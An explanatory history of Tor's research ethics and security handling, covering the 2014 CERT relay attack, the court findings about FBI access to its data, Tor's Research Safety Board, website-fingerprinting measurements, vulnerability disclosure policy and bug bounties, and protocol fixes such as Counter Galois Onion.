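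An intelligence agency that had recorded the encrypted traffic might also manage to decrypt it years later. In arma's words, the attack "puts users at risk indefinitely into the future". The researchers could destroy their own records but could not take back the signals they had sent.

### What Tor knew, and when

Tor's monitoring software had reported the relays when they joined. The developers looked at them, decided they were too small a part of the network to worry about, and left them in. Such alerts were rare enough to take seriously. The Tor Project's detection rule flags any hourly list with 50 or more new relays, when six is typical. Winter and colleagues ran it on nine years of records and got 47 alerts, with no apparent false alarms.

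The decision was wrong but understandable. By the usual rule of squaring the attacker's share, someone with 6.4% of capacity at both ends sees only 0.4% of circuits, but this figure doesn't account for how many users will pick up a hostile guard over several months. arma wrote that Tor needed better ways to keep in touch with whoever runs a large group of relays.

Meanwhile the researchers were preparing to go public. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, gives a timeline in Princeton CITP's *Why were CERT researchers attacking Tor?* (2014). The researchers proposed a talk to the Black Hat security conference between February and early April. The Tor Project heard about the research in the spring and asked for details, but the researchers declined to give any. In early June, Black Hat posted an abstract in which they claimed to have a way to locate onion services. Sophos (2015), a security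 company, later quoted a line from it: "We know because we tested it, in the wild". In late June, the researchers gave Tor some hints about relay early cells. Tor's developers searched the network for that kind of signal, and on 4 July they found and removed the relays.

Black Hat canceled the talk on 21 July because SEI had not approved the material for release. The same day, Dingledine (2014) told Tor's mailing list in *Cancelled black hat talk* that the project had not asked for the cancellation. He had informally seen some materials but never the slides. Less than two hours later, he wrote that he thought he had worked out the attack and how to fix it, although "it sure would have been smoother if they'd opted to tell us everything". He was trying to be "delicate" to avoid discouraging future researchers from reporting what they find. On 30 July, he announced that he had "timed out on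 them" and released the fixes.

The update stopped relays from passing on the signal. It also prepared for a later switch from three guards to one, which would have cut the 18% chance to 6.4%. Tor's developers still did not know whether they had found all the relays, or what data the attackers had kept.

In *Did Carnegie Mellon Attack Tor for the FBI?* (2015), the security writer Bruce Schneier accused CERT of never telling Tor about the weakness. A month later he added a correction: "I was wrong. CERT did disclose to Tor." Dingledine's messages only partly support the correction. CERT's researchers told Tor enough to find the attack, but only after it had been possible for months, and then they stopped answering email. Jansen's group, by contrast, had reported its attack before it put anyone in danger and had helped design the defense. CERT's conduct was hard to explain for an organization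 whose purpose was to get vulnerabilities fixed. Felten pointed out that its staff had attacked users, withheld information from the maintainer, and kept withholding it from the public after the fix.

### The alleged FBI payment

On 11 November 2015, Motherboard, a technology news site, reported that, according to court documents, a "university-based research institute" had helped the FBI identify suspects. One suspect was Brian Farrell, whom prosecutors accused of helping to run Silk Road 2.0, a drug market on an onion service. Another was charged with possessing child pornography.

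In response, the Tor Project's blog post *Did the FBI Pay a University to Attack Tor Users?* alleged that the FBI had paid the Carnegie Mellon researchers to attack onion service users "in a broad sweep" and then search the data for people to accuse of crimes. The Tor Project wrote that it had been told the payment was at least $1 million. Techdirt's *Tor Project Claims FBI Paid Carnegie Mellon $1 Million To Deanonymize Tor Users* (2015) noted that the source was anonymous.

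The FBI denied paying $1 million for the attack. Carnegie Mellon University's denial was narrower. Its *Media Statement* (2015) complained of inaccurate reports and said that the university sometimes receives subpoenas for its research and "receives no funding for its compliance", which could be true whether or not someone paid for the research itself. FCW's *CMU denies working for the FBI in targeting Tor users* (2015) fairly described the university as "vaguely denying" the claim.

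A judge settled part of the dispute three months later. Farrell's lawyers had asked for more information about how the researchers found him and what contact they had with the government. Judge Richard Jones refused the request in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Defendant's Motion to Compel* (2016), but he confirmed that SEI had identified Farrell's internet address while running computers on the Tor network, that the Defense Department had funded the research, and that law enforcement had obtained the address with a subpoena.

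So the Tor Project was right about who had attacked its users and right that the FBI had obtained some of the results, but it has not produced evidence of the payment. The order neither confirms nor rules out a payment, although Jones noted that the government had already given the defense the relevant contracts between SEI, the Justice Department and the Defense Department, and an account of their meetings. In *Carnegie Mellon University attacked Tor was subpoenaed by feds*, Motherboard called the $1 million claim unsubstantiated, after asking the Tor Project about it in light of the subpoena and getting no answer. Motherboard also asked the FBI how agents had known there was research to subpoena. A spokesperson referred the question to the university, which had nothing to add. In *DoD Documents and Emails on CMU SEI's Tor Research*, the reporter Joseph Cox requested records from the Defense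 Department's inspector general, whose office found none.

Jones also ruled that identifying Farrell's address was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the US government. He reasoned that Tor users hand their addresses to "complete strangers" who run relays, and that the Tor Project itself warns them that they might not stay anonymous. In his view they were "taking a significant gamble". This is accurate about the address, but Tor's design depends on the stranger who sees a user's address not learning where the user is going. An address alone shows only that someone uses Tor. Farrell's became useful to the FBI because SEI had connected it to Silk Road 2.0, a connection the order hardly discusses. Jones also did not have to decide whether the experiment itself was lawful or ethical.

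SEI also had data on people other than Farrell. According to the search warrant in his case, investigators obtained about 78 addresses that had accessed the market's section for sellers. Motherboard linked the same research to a guilty plea in a child pornography case and to a drug case in Ireland. Loesing and colleagues had warned in 2010 that anything researchers record about Tor users might be subpoenaed, as SEI's data later was. Jansen's 2,800 clients were simulated, so a subpoena for his data would not have exposed any real users.

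### The line Tor drew

In its November 2015 statement, the Tor Project wrote that it strongly supported independent research on its software and network, but that this attack "crosses the crucial line between research and endangering innocent users". It ruled out paid experiments that "indiscriminately endanger strangers without their knowledge or consent". It also objected that the police could get around the rules of evidence by having a university do their work. It said it had seen no sign of a warrant or of approval by the university's ethics board.

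The two studies differed in whose traffic the researchers used. The payment matters for the complaint about police work, but the users would have been in the same danger if the FBI had paid nothing. Military money does not distinguish the studies, since Jansen and one of his co-authors worked for a Navy laboratory. The Carnegie Mellon team may not have needed real users to demonstrate its attack. According to Motherboard, SEI also submitted a paper on unmasking onion services to an academic conference, apparently based on simulations.

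In Cryptography Engineering's *Why the Tor attack matters*, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that the attack might have exposed thousands of people besides the defendants. The obvious defense of the researchers is that they helped to catch people accused of serious crimes. Green conceded that it was hard to feel much sympathy for the defendants, but he saw no reason to think that they were the only people affected. He allowed that the researchers might have taken strict precautions to protect bystanders, but the university had published nothing about any. Precautions with the researchers' own data would not have helped the users whose lookups they had signaled to guards run by other people.

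What counts as "endangering" is still open to argument. Dingledine himself had taken part in the long-circuit tests that knocked out relays on the live network. Losing a connection is much less serious than losing anonymity, but the 2015 statement does not specify how much disruption a researcher may cause or who should decide. The Tor Project and outside researchers took up such questions in the written rules that followed.

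Murdoch, who had traced Tor circuits himself in 2005, thought the affair would make other researchers' work harder. In *How Tor's privacy was (momentarily) broken, and the questions it raises*, published on Bentham's Gaze, he wrote that the Tor Project had always given researchers the benefit of the doubt when their experiments caused unusual activity on the network, but that after 2014 it might block them immediately. The project had also become slower to trust new relays. By February 2016, according to Winter and colleagues, a relay had to wait 96 hours before it could serve as an onion service directory, which gave the developers more time to find out who was running it.

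## 2015 onward: Tor's guidelines and its Research Safety Board

Tor's developers began writing rules for researchers a month before they publicly accused the FBI of paying for the CERT attack. At a meeting in October 2015, they agreed on six guidelines and a rough review process. Aaron Johnson posted these to their mailing list in *Guidelines and processes for ethical Tor research*. Under the guidelines, researchers should use a test network if at all possible. They should collect only data that would be acceptable to publish, collect no more than they need, and make it less precise, for example by adding random noise. They should consider what someone could learn by combining it with other data, and argue explicitly that the benefits outweigh the risks. Anyone planning work on the live network would describe it to a "Tor Review Group" of developers and researchers, privately if they preferred,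 and revise the plan based on the group's comments.

Dingledine, posting as arma, had already asked for something similar on the project's bug tracker. In the ticket *Add an 'ethics and safety' paragraph to*, he called a review board for live experiments "the ideal case". He also wanted to tell researchers not to exploit a weakness that the project would rather fix.

In November 2015, the Tor Project posted a longer draft with three examples of unacceptable research. These were running a directory relay to harvest onion addresses and then publish or visit them, running an exit relay to read or alter the traffic leaving it, and running a relay that deliberately malfunctions, for instance by blocking chosen sites. One reader asked why harvesting addresses was worse than finding them with a web crawler. Another replied that harvesting also collects addresses their owners meant to keep private.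 The Tor Project conceded in the draft that such rules "cannot restrain the unscrupulous or unethical".

### The present guidelines

The review group became the Tor Research Safety Board, which now has nine guidelines and no list of forbidden experiments. Two of the guidelines are that researchers should use a test network whenever possible and that it is safest to attack only their own traffic. Jansen's group used a test network in 2014 when it crashed simulated relays. Øverlier and Syverson attacked only their own traffic in 2006 when they searched for their own onion services on the live network.

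Under the four guidelines on data, researchers should collect only what is safe to make public, leave out what they don't need, limit the data's detail, and take reasonable precautions over who can access it. The first is the strictest, and CERT's records would have failed it badly. If a dataset is safe to publish, a thief or prosecutor who obtains it can do little harm with it.

The remaining three guidelines are about judgment. The benefits should outweigh the risks, researchers should consider other people's datasets when assessing those risks, and they should ask whether users meant the data to be private.

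Dropping the bans made the rules more flexible. In 2017, the Board advised a group that wanted to run directory relays to find out how long onion services stay online. That is close to the harvesting that the 2015 draft had ruled out, but the group planned to count addresses without revealing them. The rules are also vaguer as a result. "Whenever possible" leaves a lot to the researcher's judgment, and although the Board planned to expand each guideline into a few paragraphs, none appear on its page.

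Like the Tor Project's 2015 statement, the guidelines also set no limit on how much an experiment may slow the network or break connections, so researchers set their own. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services (Extended Version)*, flooded their own onion services, but the traffic had to pass through other people's relays. They limited themselves to fifteen heavy experiments a month and spread the load over up to 160 introduction points. They estimated that each relay would carry at most 0.8% of the monthly traffic that Tor recommends a relay be able to handle.

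### What happens to a submission

The Board asks applicants what they hope to learn and why it is useful, what exactly they will do, what attacks or risks their work might create or assist, and why the plan is worthwhile despite the remaining risks. Applicants use the guidelines to write their own assessment, and the Board comments on it, ideally before the experiment starts.

Board member Elahi (2016) sent an early applicant a longer questionnaire that shows what reviewers look for. It asks whether the researchers could get the answer by calculation or from existing data. If a test network won't do, they have to say what it lacks, such as realistic users or load. It also asks whether they will handle only their own traffic or other people's as well, and whether they will run modified Tor software.

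The Board keeps submissions confidential unless the applicants say otherwise. Reviewers know who the applicants are and may contact them with questions. Applicants can also learn something useful, such as whether another group's experiment is about to spoil their results.

Syverson (2016) sent three reviewers' combined reply to a team of University of Maryland undergraduates who wanted to read "dark web" forums and buy goods from markets there. The reviewers saw no danger specific to Tor but warned the students to protect themselves and to think about the ethics of paying criminals. One reviewer asked at what point pages that require registration stop being public, and called it "a slippery argument" to say that anybody could have gone through the same eighteen steps.

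They referred most of these questions to the university's own ethics board. The Board calls itself a safety board rather than an ethics board and does not replace university review. It does not claim a veto, and it says it is not adding a "bottleneck" to research because it does not insist on vetting plans first. It encourages researchers to publish their assessment once the work is public, so that others can use it as a model.

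### One case from request to paper

In *Request for feedback on measuring popularity of Facebook onion site front page*, Jansen (2017) asked in July for advice on an experiment that later became case 2017-03. His group was studying website fingerprinting, in which an attacker uses the pattern of someone's traffic to guess which site they are visiting. Researchers usually assumed the attacker was watching from the user's guard or the connection to it. Jansen's group wanted to try fingerprinting from middle relays, which see neither the user's address nor the site's.

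Even a correct guess from a middle relay reveals only that somebody using a particular guard visited a particular site. But clients choose a new middle relay for every circuit, so a few middle relays soon carry a fair sample of everyone's traffic. Jansen proposed using this to count visits to Facebook's onion site. His group had already trained its software on its own visits, which its client marked so that the relays would record nobody else's, but the count would involve real users.

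Dingledine (2017), in *publish the request and response for 2017-03*, replied two weeks later with an attack that the plan would allow. Suppose another onion page produces traffic that looks just like Facebook's. The researchers would count visits to both pages and publish the total. Facebook could then subtract its own visits to learn how popular the other page was. If the published figure implied 1,000 visits and Facebook had received 900, the other page had about 100. The danger shrinks if many popular pages look like Facebook's, because Facebook couldn't tell which of them received the remaining visits.

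He also told the group to get Facebook's consent before naming it, and to say in the paper which measurements they had decided against. Otherwise someone might repeat the study on hundreds of sites whose owners would object. The group should label its relays and put up a web page explaining the research. In August, in *Two research groups studying onion services and running relays*, Dingledine (2017) told relay operators about this study and the one on directory relays, and invited them to judge the methods. One reader replied by asking whether the Board reviewed the software or only the design. It was a good question, since a bug can expose users even if the plan is sound, and Dingledine's advice to Jansen dealt only with the plan.

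### Counting without keeping records

*Inside Job* (Jansen, Juarez and colleagues, 2018) describes the finished experiment. The researchers ran 17 relays in three countries and counted events with PrivCount, a system that adds up counts across many relays without revealing any single relay's counts.

Each relay starts its counter at a random number instead of zero. Part of that number is noise, which stays in the final result. The rest is a much larger blinding value, which the relay splits among separate computers called share keepers so that they can cancel it later. Suppose one relay sees 40 visits and another sees 25. The first starts with noise of 6 and a blinding value of 7,314, so it reports 7,360. The second starts with −2 and 2,208, so it reports 2,231. The share keepers together report −9,522, which cancels the blinding values, and adding everything gives 69 instead of the true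 65. As long as one share keeper is honest, nobody can unblind a single relay's count.

The noise provides differential privacy, which means the published result must be almost as likely whether or not any one person used the network that day. The study used ε = 0.3, so one person's activity could make a given result at most e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as likely, apart from a failure chance of up to one in 1,000. This guarantee covered people who connected to the social network's onion site no more than twice a day. The relays kept details of each circuit in memory only until it closed, then updated the counters and deleted the details.

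The fingerprinting count was 10 visits, with a margin of error of ±1,200%, or about 120 visits either way, which made it useless as a measurement. The researchers had added the full amount of noise that privacy required but could process only 12% of circuits, so the noise was much larger than the signal. A second method gave a more useful figure. The social network did not hide its own location, so its connections could be recognized at the relays by their network address. The researchers counted 718 of them, or 0.52% of the onion service connections seen from the service side. This figure has a margin of error of about 92%, so the true share could have been between about 0.04% and 1%. Dingledine had predicted that the site would not be very popular.

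The researchers gave up most of their accuracy to protect users, but an attacker wouldn't add noise or delete the records. In the same live test, the software recognized 374 of 623 visits (60%) by the researchers' own crawler, so the technique worked to some degree.

The researchers labeled their relays and put up the web page, but they did not get consent. They wrote to the company and went ahead when it did not answer. They argued that the site did not need anonymity because it made no attempt to hide its location. They describe it in the paper only as a social networking site, although the Board had already published Jansen's request with "Facebook" in the subject line.

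### What a test network leaves out

Researchers can run many experiments without the live network. Chutney, a Tor Project tool, starts a small private network of real Tor programs, often on a single computer, and is good for checking whether an attack or a fix works at all. Shadow, the simulator that Jansen's group used in 2014, adds realistic delays and congestion. In 2017, Goulet, Mittal and colleagues, including Dingledine and Jansen, proposed a separate Tor network spread over a wide area, on which researchers could choose how simulated users behave and upload modified software.

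Test networks are still limited by their simulated users. Jansen's group simulated 2,800 users in 2014. According to *A traffic analysis attack against Introduction Protocol and Onion Services* (2026), the real network has about 550,000 active users in a typical ten minutes, with about 1.4 million circuits open at once. The researchers argued that no test network could reproduce this mixture of relays, routes and traffic, so they tested their attack on the live network. *The Cost of Stability* (2026) gives a similar reason. The argument is reasonable for attacks that pick one person's traffic out of everyone else's, but it would have been a weak reason to test the relay-crashing attack on the live network, since a relay runs out of memory in much the same way regardless of who fills it.

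Website fingerprinting shows how misleading laboratory results can be. The first attempt on Tor recognized 3% of visits, and by 2018, as Jansen and colleagues noted, researchers were reporting more than 90% under certain conditions. Those conditions often made the task easier, because an automated browser loaded the front pages of a fixed list of popular sites, one at a time, and the software only had to identify which site on the list was being loaded.

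The results depend heavily on the length of the list. In *Inside Job*, the best of three programs identified all visits when there were 10 onion sites to choose from, 76% with 100 sites and 63% with 1,000. A real attacker would also encounter visits to sites that are not on the list. The researchers built a version to handle these, and it recognized 40% of visits to the social network and wrongly flagged 0.6% of visits to other sites. At the popularity they measured, 100,000 onion site visits would include 520 to the social network. The software would identify 208 of them and raise 597 false alarms, so about one alarm in four would be right.

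Mike Perry, a Tor developer, had raised this kind of objection on Tor's blog in 2013. He argued that researchers tested too few pages, ignored much of what people do in a browser, and played down false alarms. Perry was responsible for Tor Browser and so had an interest in the answer, but independent researchers then tested the assumptions behind these attacks. In *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (2014), Juarez, Afroz and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the attacker and the victim used different browser versions or when the victim had several tabs open. Accuracy also fell as websites changed, to below 50% in less than ten days.

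Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, were the first to evaluate the attack on real users' traffic. They collected labeled examples at an exit relay, which can see which site a circuit is for, and trained their software on the traffic as it passed so that they didn't have to store it. Accuracy was above 95% when they monitored five popular sites and fell below 80% when they monitored 25. Perry was therefore right that laboratory figures exaggerated the threat to ordinary browsing, but the attack may still work well for a government that cares about visits to only a few sites.

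Because they had kept none of their data, nobody could use it to check their work. To fix this, Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024) built a dataset that others could reuse, described in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*. For 13 weeks in 2023, they ran eight exit relays and recorded the timing and direction of traffic on a random sample of just over 13.9 million circuits. They left out exact dates and replaced site names with codes, then destroyed the secret value needed to reverse them.

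The real traffic was very different from laboratory traffic. The researchers reviewed 28 earlier datasets, all made with automated browsers. In their own data, half of all circuits carried 25 cells or fewer, too few for most web pages, and 80% of the sites appeared only once. Among the sites with enough traffic to compare, the typical one accounted for 0.05% of visits, compared with 1% and 0.4% in two recent laboratory datasets. An attacker looking for a site that rare needs a far lower rate of false alarms. Jansen's later work with the data also suggests that attacks are much less accurate than laboratory tests had indicated, though another group has since achieved higher accuracy with different software.

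Recruiting volunteers would have solved the problem of consent, but the researchers rejected this because volunteers would not be typical users and the study would then involve human subjects, which they thought would add significant risk.

The Board reviewed this plan as well. It asked for more detail on the scope of the measurement and on how the group would inform those affected, and it preferred that the data go only to verified researchers who requested it. That preference fits poorly with its own guideline that researchers should collect only what is safe to make public, since there would be no need to check who receives entirely safe data. The Board seems to have accepted a small risk in return for evidence that no test network could supply. When the researchers announced the plan to the Tor community, the main response was that they should collect more, which they declined to do.

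### Why researchers take the advice

A researcher who runs relays on the live network needs the directory authorities to keep them on the list. The authorities routinely remove relays with outdated software. *Sociotechnical Aspects of Tor Relay Rejection* (Dejaeghere, Goffaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such round excluded about 10% of all relays. The Board tells researchers that the authorities have also been quicker to remove suspicious-looking relays since the CERT attack. It says that if the authorities' operators know about a study and can read why it is worthwhile, they will "likely leave your relays in place". Otherwise, the experiment may end halfway through.

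The directory authorities' threat works only on people who need relays. Lee and colleagues studied an attacker who runs no relays and instead uses the traffic summaries that internet providers already keep, with one packet in 1,000 sampled and the totals added up each minute. They started downloads from an onion service in a recognizable pattern and identified the service in all 97 trials at that sampling rate. The authorities could do nothing to a provider that tried this.

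The other pressure on academics comes from the program committees that choose conference papers. The Board wants their reviewers to expect a section on safety in every Tor paper, but not to treat its guidelines as a checklist. *The Cost of Stability* nevertheless uses them much like one, going through all nine in turn. This is better than not discussing safety, but it is the researchers' own account, written after the experiment. Anyone can follow the guidelines, or claim to, without contacting the Board.

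Review by people who know Tor is useful because university ethics boards may not treat research on Tor traffic as human subjects research. *TORCHLIGHT* (2025) collected traffic leaving Tor to study attacks on internet-connected devices, and filtered out requests to the million most popular domains to avoid recording ordinary users. The researchers' university decided that the work was not human subjects research because the data were anonymous. Jansen's institution decided the same about his dataset of real traffic. The Tor Project took the opposite view in its 2015 draft, that "research on humans' data is human research", and told researchers not to set up exit relays to read traffic.

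The guidelines have also had some influence outside Tor. *Guidelines for Performing Safe Measurement on the Internet* (Learmonth, 2024), a draft for internet measurement researchers in general, takes many of its recommendations from the Board. It adds others, such as keeping a list of computers whose owners have asked not to be scanned.

### Who sits on the Board, and what it publishes

The Board agrees that malicious people will ignore the guidelines, and says its aim is to support those who want to cooperate. The guidelines may still help against people who ignore them, because once legitimate studies label their relays, a large group of unexplained relays, like CERT's in 2014, is easier to recognize.

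Another objection is that Tor is judging research on itself and might discourage embarrassing attacks. Dingledine sits on the Board and wrote the reply to Jansen. But the published cases show no sign of such discouragement, and Dingledine suggested ways to make Jansen's attack study safer and more informative. The Board also says that most of its members are professors and other researchers. Its 12 members include Danezis, who helped to trace Tor circuits from outside in 2005, and McCoy, whose recording of users' traffic in 2008 drew criticism.

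The ties among the researchers are closer. Three of the five people who wrote *Inside Job* (Jansen, Juarez and Elahi) are listed as current Board members, and Elahi was already handling a case for the Board in 2016. T Wilson-Brown, who suggested the direct count, wrote much of the software and ran some of the relays, is also listed. In a field this small, the people best able to review a plan are often colleagues or competitors of the people who wrote it. The Board could at least publish who reviewed each case and who recused themselves.

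The Board's public record is thin. Its list of cases has nine entries and ends in 2017. Four entries have published documents, two are still anonymous while papers are under review, and three are still labelled "under review". In a 2018 report, the Tor Project said that more than a dozen research groups had asked for advice, but it gave no details. Only members can read the archive of the Board's mailing list, *tor-research-safety*. The Board also planned its public list as a library of "success cases", so even a complete list might not show how often it had called a plan too dangerous or how often researchers had gone ahead anyway.

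The Board is still active. Jansen, Wails and Johnson received a score of "No Objections" for their 2023 measurement. Lee and colleagues consulted the Board before they collected traffic at a guard relay, which sees users' addresses. They replaced the addresses with codes, kept the key off the disk and destroyed it when collection ended. According to their October 2026 paper, they revised their plan four times in response to the Board's comments, then "obtained approval" and strictly followed the approved plan.

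*A Privacy-Preserving Longevity Study of Tor’s Hidden Services* (2019) also says the Board "approves only projects with minimal privacy risks", though "approves" is a stronger word than the Board uses for what it does. The Board has no formal power to refuse a project, but a researcher who hopes to keep relays running and get a paper accepted has good reason to treat its comments as conditions.

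## 2016 to 2026: how Tor handles reports, fixes, payment and credit

The Research Safety Board advises on experiments before they start. Once someone has found a weakness, Tor's developers must decide who may know about it, how quickly to fix it and what the finder gets. They set out their rules in the Tor Project's *Tor software security issue response policy* (2020), after years of making most such decisions "under stress and pressure". The first rule, "When in doubt, protect users", overrides all the others.

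### From a private email to a release

Someone who finds a serious flaw in Tor emails a private list. Flaws that are minor or already public can be reported on the public bug tracker. The developers of the affected program and Tor's research director, Roger Dingledine, see a private report immediately and work with the finder on a fix. The people who package Tor for different operating systems learn only that a security release is coming and how serious the flaw is.

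The developers then handle the flaw according to its severity.

| Level | Typical example | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Matching traffic at both ends of a circuit | Discuss it in public and ask researchers for help |
| Low | A crash that only the program's own user can cause | Discuss it in public and fix it in the development version |
| Medium | A remote crash that affects only relays | Keep it private and release several fixes together |
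| High | A bug that makes clients reveal who they are | Keep it private and fix all affected versions as soon as possible |
| Critical | A bug that lets an attacker run code remotely | The same as for high |

By these examples, the attack that Jansen's group reported in 2013 would count as medium because it crashed only relays, even though it could also expose an onion service within hours. The developers call the categories approximate and can move a flaw to a higher or lower one.

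When Tor's developers keep a flaw private, they still open an empty ticket, reserve a number in a public registry and announce that a fix is coming, but they hold back the details until they release the fix. Someone who finds a flaw and plans to present it at a conference can ask them to wait until the day of the talk, for up to 60 days. They won't wait if someone else discovers the flaw or if attackers are using it on real users. The CERT researchers could not have asked for a delay under this rule, because they were themselves exposing real users.

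Vulnerabilities do not stay secret for long after a release fixes them, because Tor's source code is public and anyone can see what changed. In May 2026, James compared Tor 0.4.9.7 with the previous version and posted the list of fixes to a security mailing list while the tickets were still private (*Vulnerability fixes in Tor 0.4.9.7*, James, 2026). For a September release, the developers planned to keep the tickets private for about another week. The delay helps relay operators who update promptly, but a skilled attacker can study the changed code on the first day.

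### The public registry

The Tor Project's *TROVE*, the Tor Registry Of Vulnerabilities and Exposures, has one row for each flaw. TROVE-2021-006, for example, is a high-severity flaw in the code that decodes the document describing an onion service. It could make the program read memory beyond the end of the data. It first appeared in version 0.3.0.1-alpha, and the developers fixed it in four releases, one for each affected series. The row also gives the ticket and the flaw's number in the international CVE catalog, so an operator can check whether a particular version is safe, but it has no column for who found the flaw.

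After nine years, the registry had fewer than 60 entries in November 2025. The entry numbers for 2026 alone had reached 75 by mid-November, according to *tor daemon Changelog*, a guide for people who run relays. Much of the increase came from AI. In the September release notes, forwarded by James (2026) in *Security Release 0.4.9.12*, the developers attributed several high-severity reports to "the exciting and controversial world of LLMs" (large language models). They also began to release a new version every two weeks.

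Some of these bugs were very old. TROVE-2026-043 was 13 years old and dates from version 0.2.4.14-alpha, the June 2013 release that contained the defense against Jansen's relay-crashing attack. That defense freed memory when a relay ran short, but it could free data that other parts of the program were still using, which might also crash the relay.

Working this fast caused mistakes. A build error in the release of 6 May emptied the list of relays that new clients use to join the network, and the developers issued another version the next day. In June they published two security releases two days apart and, in the rush, did not announce the first (Tor Project, 2026). A release on 28 October made older clients shut down, and undoing the change took a week.

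Delaying a fix also leaves relays exposed to attack. Relays limit how much of their resources each client can use, but until November 2026 they counted each IPv6 address as a separate client. A single IPv6 network commonly has 2⁶⁴ addresses, so an attacker could avoid the limits by repeatedly switching addresses. The developers fixed this flaw on 13 November. By then they had almost certainly known about it for more than nine weeks, because its ticket has a lower number than one they resolved on 8 September. At that point, a flood of circuits was overwhelming relays across the network, and the Tor Project's *Security Release 0.4.9.17* (2026) describes the IPv6 fix as especially important. It isn't clear whether the attackers were using this flaw. A weakness that only slows or crashes relays is normally medium severity, and the policy allows the developers to hold the fixes for such weaknesses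 and release them in a batch.

### What a report is worth

The Tor Project started paying for bug reports in January 2016, by invitation only, through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Georg Koppen, who led the Tor Browser team, said in *Tor Project Launches Public Bug Bounty Program* that starting small had let the developers learn how much work it took to answer reports and fix the bugs. The private program paid $2,200 for seven findings, or a little over $300 each. In 2017, the Tor Project opened the program to everyone and offered up to $4,000 per flaw. Koppen was surprised that bounty hunters also found bugs in other software that Tor uses.

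According to old bug bounty terms kept on HackerOne, in April 2021 the Tor Project offered $100 to $500 for a low-severity bug in the main Tor program, $500 to $2,000 for a medium one and $2,000 to $4,000 for one that exposed or compromised users. Tor Browser had separate rates, including $3,000 for a bug that made the browser connect directly to an address of the attacker's choice. *Tor Browser flaw lets websites uncover users' IP addresses* (Mann, 2026) described such a flaw in November 2026. A website could use it to learn a visitor's real IP address without running any relays. A $3,000 reward is small for a flaw like that, so people who report them to Tor must have reasons other than money.

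The 2021 terms also excluded attacks that arose from "unanswered research questions". The list of exclusions linked to Fu's 2009 tagging attack and the attack that CERT ran in 2014. A bug hunter could earn $100 for a harmless memory error but nothing for reporting the method that had exposed real users. The exclusion was somewhat reasonable, because a bounty pays for problems that developers can fix, and without it anyone could claim money for pointing out again that Tor does not stop traffic confirmation. But it meant that researchers who worked on the deepest problems had to get their reward from publishing papers.

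The current terms, dated 2 May 2026, still promise different payment tiers for Tor and Tor Browser but no longer list the amounts. Under a rule added in April, the Tor Project closes AI-generated reports as "informational" unless the sender has checked them thoroughly by hand and includes a working demonstration. Since May, it has also asked senders which tools they used, including the name of any language model. Tor's maintainers decide what counts as a vulnerability, and an outside panel decides whether to pay. People who email the developers directly instead are not eligible for a bounty.

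The terms include a safe harbor. The Tor Project will not sue anyone who follows the policy, and if a third party sues them, the Project will make it known that they complied.

Tor's rewards come from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies pay into. HackerOne has paused new submissions to the fund because AI was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them, as Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reported. Node.js, another project that relied on the fund, stopped paying bounties as a result. The Tor Project's May terms still named the fund as the source of its rewards, so it is unclear whether a finder can still expect to be paid.

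Tor's policy is to credit people who find flaws unless they ask otherwise, and it accepts pseudonyms. Goulet (2026), in *[RELEASE] Tor stable 0.4.8.24 and 0.4.9.7* credited Brian Carpenter under both his name and his alias, and others only as "aptupdate", "Fwame" and "cypherpunks". One credit went to Anas Cherni of the company Calif.io "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research" (Claude is Anthropic's AI model). In the September release notes, however, the developers thanked no one by name for the flaws that AI had helped to find. The finders may have asked not to be named, or the developers may have had too many reports to keep crediting people individually.

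### Weaknesses that a patch cannot remove

An implementation bug is a mistake in the code that developers can correct in a release. A design weakness remains even if the code is perfect, and removing it may mean changing the protocol for every client and relay or accepting a slower network. Tor's policy puts weaknesses with no known practical solution in the research category, even if they matter as much as a high-severity bug.

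The registry does not always make this distinction clear. TROVE-2021-009 concerns exit relays' memory of recent lookups of website names. An attacker can ask an exit relay about a rarely visited site and find out whether someone has just visited it. The registry lists two releases with a fix, but Perry explains in the latest version of *A New Threat Model for the Tor Protocol* that the fix only randomized how long a relay remembers a name. An attacker can still send a second request whose answer the relay is sure to have and see which reply arrives first. The second reply arrives first only if the relay does not remember the site.

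Tagging attacks took much longer to fix. Tor's old encryption combined each bit of a cell with a bit of key, using an operation written ⊕ that gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Applying the same key twice cancels it. If P is the original data and K₁, K₂ and K₃ are the keys shared with the three relays, the client sends

P ⊕ K₁ ⊕ K₂ ⊕ K₃

A hostile guard removes K₁ as it should, but also adds a tag T, such as the user's internet address. The middle relay removes K₂ and the exit relay removes K₃, which leaves P ⊕ T. The attacker puts the tag in a part of the cell where P is predictable, so a hostile exit can read T, remove it and process the cell normally. If the exit is honest, the cell fails its integrity check and the circuit breaks.

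In their reply to Fu, Tor's developers had asked for an argument that tagging could be much more effective than timing. In 2012, pseudonymous writers who called themselves raccoons gave them one. The attacker breaks every circuit it can't trace and the client replaces it, so the attacker ends up carrying only circuits it can trace. Perry calculates that an attacker with 10% of exit capacity and a signal such as a tag breaks nine circuits, on average, for each one it captures. Without a signal, the attacker has to break circuits one relay at a time. Even if it also had 10% of middle relays, it would break 99 circuits for each capture, which a client is more likely to notice.

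The replacement is Counter Galois Onion (CGO). If anyone alters a cell encrypted with CGO, the whole cell turns to noise when an honest relay decrypts it, and so does everything that follows on that circuit. A hostile exit cannot recover the tag or keep using the circuit. CGO first appeared in a test version in September 2025, in the Tor Project's *[RELEASE] Tor stable 0.4.8.18 and alpha 0.4.9.3-alpha*. A stable version followed in February 2026, when David (2026), in *[RELEASE] Tor 0.4.9.5 stable*, named CGO's four designers. The directory authorities have required relays to support it since 28 October 2026, more than 17 years after Fu's talk.

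Even then, the new design had an ordinary bug. Until September 2026, clients used CGO only with the last relay in a circuit and kept the old encryption for the others. The developers registered the bug as TROVE-2026-033 and fixed it in a routine security release.

CGO also stops a guard from changing the cell headers, which CERT's researchers used for their signal in 2014. Relays at the far end of a circuit can still alter headers on the way back to the client, unless the client notices and closes the circuit. They can also send meaningless cells that the client ignores but a hostile guard can count. Arti, the new version of Tor written in Rust, closes circuits that carry such cells. The older program, which relays still run, needs an add-on to do so.

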